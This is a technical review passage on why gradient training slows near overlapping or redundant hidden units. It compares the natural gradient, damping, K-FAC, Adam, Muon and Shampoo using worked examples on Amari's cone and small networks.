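Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks with biases and standard random initialisation on smooth and rough targets. A substantial share entered channels, and the share was larger for rough targets. In networks with three hidden layers, channels appeared in every layer. Runs that entered channels reached about the same training losses as runs that ended at finite weights, and in one example with two hidden units the best possible fit lies at the end of a channel. So a flat direction between two similar units can belong to a good solution. These networks had at most 16 units per layer. Martinelli and colleagues expect channels in large models too, but say they are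 still working to measure how common channels are there.

### Duplicate and silent units in larger networks

Channels also make it harder to identify redundant units in large networks. Orhan and Pitkow measured overlap by the correlation between units' incoming weights. By this measure, the two units of a channel look nearly redundant, although the difference between them matters a great deal.

The same measure can miss real duplicates. Joudaki and colleagues prove that units can keep producing identical outputs even if their weights differ, provided certain sums of weights agree. Suppose two duplicate units, each with output $h$, feed two units in the next layer. If one receives them with weights 1 and 3 and the other with weights 3 and 1, both get an input of $4h$, even though their incoming weight vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.6. A reliable test has to compare the units' outputs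 on real inputs as well as their outgoing weights.

The broadest recent measurements come from the same study, in which architectures from fully connected networks to vision transformers accumulated frozen or duplicate units while training on a sequence of image tasks. Batch or layer normalisation generally kept both kinds of unit from becoming dominant, but it did not separate units that were already exact copies.

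In another experiment, Joudaki and colleagues trained a network on five million examples of a regression task that kept changing. Under stochastic gradient descent, the loss rose and the hidden units' outputs became less diverse. Halfway through, they switched to continual backpropagation, which keeps reinitialising little-used units, and both trends reversed. The method's advantage over ordinary training increased with network size, so larger models may suffer more from redundancy when tasks change. Restoring diversity can therefore restore learning, but reinitialising units also changes the size of their weights and introduces new random features, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of separating duplicate units.

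These experiments concern loss of plasticity, which is different from a plateau within a single training run. None of the studies traces such a plateau in a large model to overlapping or silent units, or follows those units through the pretraining of a large language model. Ramachandran and Sra measured merging in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic.

A convincing test would identify pairs of units that compute nearly the same thing during a plateau and check whether they separate just before the loss drops. It would then push some of those pairs apart early. If this shortened the plateau, and random changes of the same size did not, the overlap would be a cause of the delay. Pushing units apart is already feasible in small networks, since Joudaki and colleagues separated copied units with a single step of weak gradient noise.

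## Natural gradient and other ways past the slowdown

The natural gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix $G$, works well near singularities in small models. But $G$ has no inverse on the singular region itself, and it is too big to store in large networks.

### The natural gradient on the cone

On Amari's cone with $c=1$ and the target at $\xi=1$, $\theta=0$, the Fisher matrix is diagonal with entries $2$ and $\xi^2$. Dividing the two equations of gradient flow by these entries gives

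$$\dot\xi=\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}-\xi,\qquad \dot\theta=-\frac{\sin\theta}{\xi}.$$

The ordinary gradient changes the angle $\theta$ at the rate $-\xi\sin\theta$. At $\theta=150°$ and $\xi=0.067$, a point on the slow manifold, this rate is about $-0.03$, compared with about $-7.5$ for the natural gradient. The mean moves around the cone at a speed of $\xi|\dot\theta|$, which is 0.002 under the ordinary gradient and 0.5 under the natural gradient. Under the natural gradient this speed equals $\sin\theta$, however close the weights are to the tip.

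Starting on the slow manifold at 175°, ordinary gradient flow takes about 265 time units to reach 90°. Natural gradient flow takes about 0.006, because the circle around the cone is very short near the tip. But training uses finite steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first natural gradient step from this point would change the angle by 262°, so the method needs smaller steps near the tip.

The natural gradient does worse than the ordinary gradient if training starts on the other half of the cone, where $\xi$ is negative. There $\dot\theta=\sin\theta/|\xi|$, which drives the angle towards 180°, where nothing pushes $\xi$ past zero. The tip is the point of that half closest to the target, so natural gradient flow converges to it and stays on the wrong half. Ordinary gradient flow can cross to the correct half because its angle turns too slowly to reach 180° before it crosses.

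Esser and Nielsen reported in 2021 that runs starting on the wrong half got stuck at the cone's tip. On their smoothed cone, gradient descent slowed near $\xi=0$ but reached the target. The natural gradient should also cross this surface, because the angular entry of $G$, now $\xi^2+\epsilon$, is never zero and the angle always turns towards the target. The smoothing slightly changes the model, putting the mean at $\xi=1$, $\theta=0$ off by 0.005 when $\epsilon=0.01$.

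### Two overlapping units

For two hidden units, Amari and colleagues analyse the natural gradient in the coordinates $\tau=(1-z^2)u^2$ and $\sigma=z(1-z^2)u^3$, where $u$ is the gap between the incoming weights and $z$ the normalised difference between the outgoing weights. Near the singularity the output is linear in $\tau$ and $\sigma$. With one input, and with the total outgoing weight and average incoming weight held fixed, their equations reduce to

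$$\dot\tau=\eta\,(\tau_*-\tau),\qquad \dot\sigma=\eta\,(\sigma_*-\sigma),$$

where $\tau_*$ and $\sigma_*$ are the target's values and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

If the target needs only one unit, both target values are zero and the error falls exponentially. For the target $\tanh(x)$ with equal outgoing weights, ordinary gradient flow takes about 6,200 time units to narrow the gap from 0.5 to 0.25, while the natural gradient takes 1.4.

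The two methods also end at different weights. Since $\tau$ and $\sigma$ shrink in proportion, $zu=\sigma/\tau$ stays constant. A run that starts at $u=0.5$ and $z=0.5$ therefore ends with a gap of 0.25 and one outgoing weight equal to zero. The units fully merge only if their outgoing weights are equal.

If the target needs both units, the natural gradient changes $\tau$ and $\sigma$ at finite speed even at the singular point, where the ordinary gradient vanishes, and the attracting part of the overlap line disappears. The general argument for several inputs assumes that a matrix of averages, built from the leading changes in the output, is invertible.

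A straight line from one leaf of the cusp to the other usually misses the singular point and meets $\tau=0$ at some nonzero $\sigma$, although Amari and colleagues describe the trajectory as passing through the singular point as if it were an ordinary point. The gap equals $\sqrt{\tau^3+\sigma^2}/|\tau|$, so it grows without bound as the line approaches $\tau=0$, and the small-gap expansion fails. The calculation shows that the weights leave quickly, but not where they go next.

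### When the Fisher matrix has no inverse

Random starting weights almost never lie exactly on the singular region of a tanh network. But in ReLU networks and transformers, continuous symmetries make $G$ singular everywhere, so natural gradient always needs a substitute for the inverse of $G$.

The pseudo-inverse inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and keeps the zero eigenvalues at zero. The linear unit $y=abx$ shows why this is reasonable. Under ordinary gradient flow, the product $p=ab$ approaches its target 50 times faster from the weights $(10,0.1)$ than from $(1,1)$. With the pseudo-inverse, the distance to the target shrinks at rate 1 from both starting points.

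*Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) gives a general formula for networks with more weights than training outputs. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of all training outputs $f$ with respect to the weights, and let $y$ be the targets. The pseudo-inverse then gives

$$\dot\theta=-J^{T}(JJ^{T})^{-1}(f-y).$$

Multiplying by $J$ gives $\dot f=-(f-y)$, so every training error decays at the same rate, whatever the other eigenvalues of $G$ are. This requires $JJ^T$ to be invertible, and an overlap can make it singular by lowering the rank of $J$.

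The pseudo-inverse is also discontinuous at a singularity. At the tip of the cone it keeps the angle fixed, even though the angular speed grows without bound as $\xi$ approaches zero. According to *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022), the resulting motion does not depend on the choice of parameters when the derivatives with respect to the weights span the whole tangent space of the model. Otherwise it generally does.

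Damping avoids the jump by adding a small constant $\delta$ to every eigenvalue of $G$ before inverting. On the cone, the angular speed becomes

$$\dot\theta=-\frac{\xi\sin\theta}{\xi^2+\delta}.$$

| Method | Angular speed at $\theta=150°$, $\xi=0.067$ | Approximate time from 175° to 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | $-0.03$ | 265 |
| Natural gradient, $\delta=0.1$ | $-0.3$ | 31 |
| Natural gradient, $\delta=0.001$ | $-6.1$ | 0.75 |
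| Natural gradient, no damping | $-7.5$ | 0.006 |

Heavy damping removes most of the benefit. The speed peaks at $\xi=\sqrt\delta$, and closer to the tip it is just the ordinary speed multiplied by $1/\delta$.

The same trade-off appears when the initial weights are small. In a chain of four weights that start at 0.01, with $\Gamma=1$, ordinary gradient flow takes about 5,000 time units to raise the weights to 0.5. The pseudo-inverse takes 0.06 units, and damping with $\delta=0.001$ takes about 5 units.

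*Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) instead adds a multiple of $G$'s diagonal to $G$. On the cone this only rescales the natural gradient, because $G$ is diagonal there. Near an overlap it acts like ordinary damping, because the null directions combine several weights whose diagonal entries are not small. The paper's experiments used automatically set damping, which could be very large early in training. Damping that large would weaken the method while a network with small initial weights is on its first plateau.

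### Cheaper approximations

In 2000, Park, Amari and Fukumizu tested an adaptive method that updates an estimate of $G^{-1}$ after each example, so it never has to invert a matrix. In a learning curve that Amari and colleagues reproduce, the adaptive method avoids the plateaus that the ordinary gradient goes through. But the number of entries in the estimate is the square of the number of weights. For the CIFAR-10 network with 410,880 weights that Kühn and Rosenow studied, storing the estimate would take about 675 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

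Keeping only the diagonal of $G$ takes the least computation, but Amari and colleagues say that it "does not work well". An example with two overlapping units shows why. Suppose their incoming weights are near 1 and differ by 0.1, and the inputs are standard normal. The part of $G$ for the two outgoing weights then has diagonal entries of about 0.39, but its smaller eigenvalue is about 0.0005, along the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other. Full inversion speeds up learning along this direction by a factor of nearly 2,000, while dividing by the diagonal entries speeds it up by a factor of only 2.5.

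The unit-wise natural gradient, which Kurita proposed in 1994 and Ollivier studied in 2015, keeps one block of $G$ for each unit, covering that unit's incoming weights. In the example, the two outgoing weights feed the same output unit, so they share a block, and the small eigenvalue appears in it. Amari and colleagues estimate that the gradient with respect to $z$ is of order $u$ and the matching entry of $G$ is of order $u^2$, so one step lowers the loss by an amount that doesn't vanish as the units merge. This doesn't hold at the best one-unit fit, where the gradient is only of order $u^2$.

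The method also misses the null directions that change the incoming weights of both hidden units, because those weights belong to different blocks. With ten inputs and one output, it detects only one of the 11 null directions at an overlap. In Ollivier's experiments, as Amari and colleagues report them, the method was more effective than LSTM, a recurrent architecture designed for long sequences, on some tasks with symbol sequences. Those experiments did not measure escape from an overlap.

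Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) approximates each layer's block of $G$ by a Kronecker product of two small matrices. One contains the correlations between the layer's inputs, and the other those between the gradients at its units. When two units overlap, their outputs are nearly identical, so the next layer's input matrix has a small eigenvalue. If the network has a single output, the gradients at the two units are also nearly proportional, so their own layer's gradient matrix has a small eigenvalue too. Together, these two matrices account for all 11 null directions.

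| Approximation | Entries for a layer with 512 inputs and 512 units | Null directions detected at an overlap, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Full block | 69 billion | 11 |
| Unit-wise | 134 million | 1 |
| K-FAC | 524,288 | 11 |
| Diagonal | 262,144 | 0 |

Shirodkar measured how the gradient matrix shrinks near a singularity in two-layer networks with five activation functions. Its smallest nonzero eigenvalue should fall as the square of the distance to the singularity, and the fitted exponents ranged from 1.91 for tanh to 2.07 for GELU. This supports using K-FAC near singularities, but the experiment tested only one of K-FAC's two factors and did not measure training speed.

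### Adam and weight symmetries

Adam also divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's gradient size. Like the diagonal approximation, it cannot detect a null direction that combines several weights. Two nearly identical units have nearly identical gradients, so Adam moves them by almost the same amount.

Adam also depends on which of several equivalent weight settings it starts from. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) demonstrates this with Adam's first step, which moves every weight by the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. In the linear unit with a learning rate of 0.01 and a target product above 1, the weights $(1,1)$ move to $(1.01,1.01)$ and the product rises by 2%. The equivalent weights $(10,0.1)$ move to $(10.01,0.11)$, and the product rises by 10%. For the two settings to stay equivalent, the larger weight would have to move ten times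 as far as in the first run and the smaller one a tenth as far.

Rotations cause a different problem. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares optimisers on fitting a matrix as a product of two others. Rotating the space the two factors share does not change their product, but when training started from rotated weights, Adam's final matrix changed by about a third of its size. Gradient descent gave the same matrix to within rounding error, and so did a version of Adam with one common scale for all weights. The same kind of rotation can be applied to the queries and keys of an attention head.

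*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) identifies this rotation as the hardest of four common symmetries for Adam. It also lists ReLU rescaling among the symmetries that per-weight scaling respects automatically, but the one-step example contradicts this.

In *Dead Directions*, Shirodkar proposes DDCAdam, a variant that respects several of these symmetries. Rescaling two neighbouring ReLU layers by $c$ and $1/c$ scales their gradients by $1/c$ and $c$. The inner product of a layer's weights and gradient therefore stays the same, as does the layer's norm times the part of the gradient perpendicular to the weights. DDCAdam computes its steps from these quantities. It then multiplies each layer's norm by a factor and scales the perpendicular step by that norm, so that equivalent weights stay equivalent.

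After 12 steps from two equivalent starting points, DDCAdam's two runs were still equivalent to within a relative error of $5\times10^{-16}$, compared with 0.013 for plain Adam. The method also handles shifts of the softmax outputs and rescaling after layer normalisation without a bias term. It doesn't cover rotations of attention heads. For ReLU layers, it covers only one common rescaling factor per layer, although each hidden unit has its own rescaling symmetry.

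An optimizer can also respect symmetries without escaping plateaus. A tanh network has no continuous symmetry at typical weights, so DDCAdam would have nothing to correct there, but training can still stall near an overlap.

### Muon and Shampoo

Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, uses $UV^T$ as its update when the gradient matrix has singular value decomposition $USV^T$. Dropping $S$, the diagonal matrix of singular values, gives every singular direction a step of the same size, whether the gradient along it is strong or weak.

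Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, study how Muon trains a product $PQ^T$ to match a target matrix. Once the singular vectors of $P$ and $Q$ have aligned with each other and with the target, the problem splits into separate scalar problems with loss $\tfrac12(m-pq)^2$. While $pq$ is below its target $m$, Muon adds the learning rate to both $p$ and $q$ at every step. These steps do not shrink when $p$ and $q$ are near zero, so there is no plateau at the start or between signals.

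Gradient descent learns the strongest signal first. Under Muon, all the singular values of the weights grow at the same rate, so the weakest signals reach their targets first because their targets are smallest. Rhee and colleagues support this account with calculations and experiments, not rigorous proofs.

For single weights, Muon uses only the sign of each gradient, and Adam does nearly the same when gradients are steady. With this sign update and a learning rate of 0.01, every weight in the chain of small weights grows from 0.01 to 0.5 in 49 steps at any depth.

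Muon and Adam differ more when hidden units overlap. Suppose the gradients of two units are $g+d$ and $g-d$, with $d$ small and perpendicular to $g$. Muon takes equally large steps along the common part $g$ and the difference $d$, so the gap between the units changes at a fixed speed. The gap shrinks at that same speed if merging the units lowers the loss. Exact copies have $d=0$, so they remain copies.

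In practice, Muon can also amplify a weak direction only up to a limit, which has an effect similar to damping. Implementations approximate $UV^T$ with five rounds of a polynomial whose linear coefficient is 3.4445, so they enlarge a small singular value by a factor of at most $3.4445^5$, or about 485. A direction with a ten-thousandth of the gradient's total size therefore gets only about a twentieth of a full step.

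With a constant learning rate, Muon oscillates around the solution because its steps do not shrink as it gets close. Rhee and colleagues show that in the aligned problem, halving the learning rate at every step near the solution makes Muon converge. Oscillation can also trap a run near zero. For example, with a learning rate of 0.02, the pair $(-0.01,0.01)$ jumps to $(0.01,-0.01)$ and back indefinitely. A smaller learning rate or a much wider model avoids this. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) also finds that Muon progresses quickly at first and overshoots later, and supports this with experiments on language models.

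Gradient noise brings back some of the stages of learning. In *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), Muon learns features in parallel with exact gradients, but one after another with small batches. Noise makes the sign of the error partly random, so the average step grows with the size of the error and stronger signals are learned faster. With this noise, a small singular value $s$ of a linear network with $L$ layers grows at a rate proportional to $s^{1-1/L}$, compared with $s^{2-2/L}$ under gradient flow. The exponent for Muon is below 1 at any depth, so the time to leave zero stays bounded however small the initial weights are, and noisy Muon can learn features in sequence without the long initial plateau.

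Long, Gu and Xie (2026), in *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon*, derive a time for Muon to escape a saddle point that doesn't increase with the number of weights $D$, while their bound for AdamW grows at least like $\sqrt D$. They assume a low-rank signal spread evenly over the weights. Part of Muon's advantage comes from the version they analyse, which multiplies every step by the square root of the matrix dimension. When they pretrained a language model with 160 million weights, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, but that alone doesn't show that saddle points had been slowing AdamW.

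Faster escape can also have a drawback. Learning the strongest signals first biases training towards simple solutions, and *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes cases where Muon's different biases lead to worse results.

Shampoo is an older relative of Muon. In the form given in *Extending μP* (2026), its update multiplies the gradient matrix on the left by $A^{-1/4}$ and on the right by $B^{-1/4}$, where $A$ and $B$ accumulate products of all past gradients, starting from $\delta$ times the identity. Without this accumulation, Shampoo becomes Muon.

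The accumulation probably makes Shampoo slower to leave a plateau. On a plateau at the start of training, gradients are tiny and $\delta$ dominates, so the update is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $1/\sqrt\delta$. On a later plateau, large gradients from earlier in training can keep the steps small. These predictions follow from the update rule and still need testing in experiments.

### Slowness in the algorithm and in the model

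Reparameterizing a model can also change the speed of gradient descent. Esser and Nielsen (2026), in *Characterizing Learning Dynamics under Relative Reparameterization of Singular Models*, replace the centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ of two Gaussians with $\mu=\mu_1$ and the difference $\Delta=\mu_2-\mu_1$, and make the same change for two hidden units. They argue that the singularity slows gradient descent because of how the algorithm measures steps, not because the model is inherently slow to train.

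They also state that gradient descent converges exponentially in the new parameters, even when the two Gaussians coincide in the target. This cannot be right. The change of parameters is linear and invertible, so it cannot change the rank of $G$. If the second Gaussian has proportion $q$, the Fisher matrix for $(\mu,\Delta)$ at $\Delta=0$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&q\\ q&q^2\end{pmatrix},$$

and its determinant is zero. The proof notes correctly that the loss curves upwards along $\Delta$ alone, but the loss stays flat to second order when $\mu$ moves at the same time to keep the overall mean fixed.

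When the mixing proportions are equal and the target is a single Gaussian, the divergence is about $\Delta^4/64$ once the mixture's mean matches the target's. Gradient flow then closes the gap $\Delta$ between the component means at the rate $\Delta^3/8$ in the original parameters and $\Delta^3/20$ in the new ones. The gap shrinks by the same power law in both, but at the same learning rate it shrinks more slowly in the new parameters.

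Esser and Nielsen ran simulations with 50,000 samples and 150 steps, and the results roughly matched their predicted rates. They also say that near the singularity the natural gradient converges well only in the new parameters. But elsewhere they explain that its path does not depend on the choice of parameters, which is correct for small steps wherever $G$ is invertible.

The power law comes from the algorithm, since the natural gradient closes the same gap exponentially. But the model limits how small a gap can be detected. With 50,000 observations, the expected difference in total log-likelihood between one Gaussian and two is below 1 when the gap is under about 0.19, so no optimiser or choice of parameters can reliably detect a smaller gap.

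A nonlinear change of parameters can remove the part of the slowdown that comes from the algorithm. If the parameters are the overall mean and $\tau=\Delta^2$, the divergence becomes $\tau^2/64$, and ordinary gradient flow shrinks $\tau$ exponentially. Finding such parameters requires knowing in advance which components will merge. That is easy for two Gaussians but not for a layer with thousands of hidden units.
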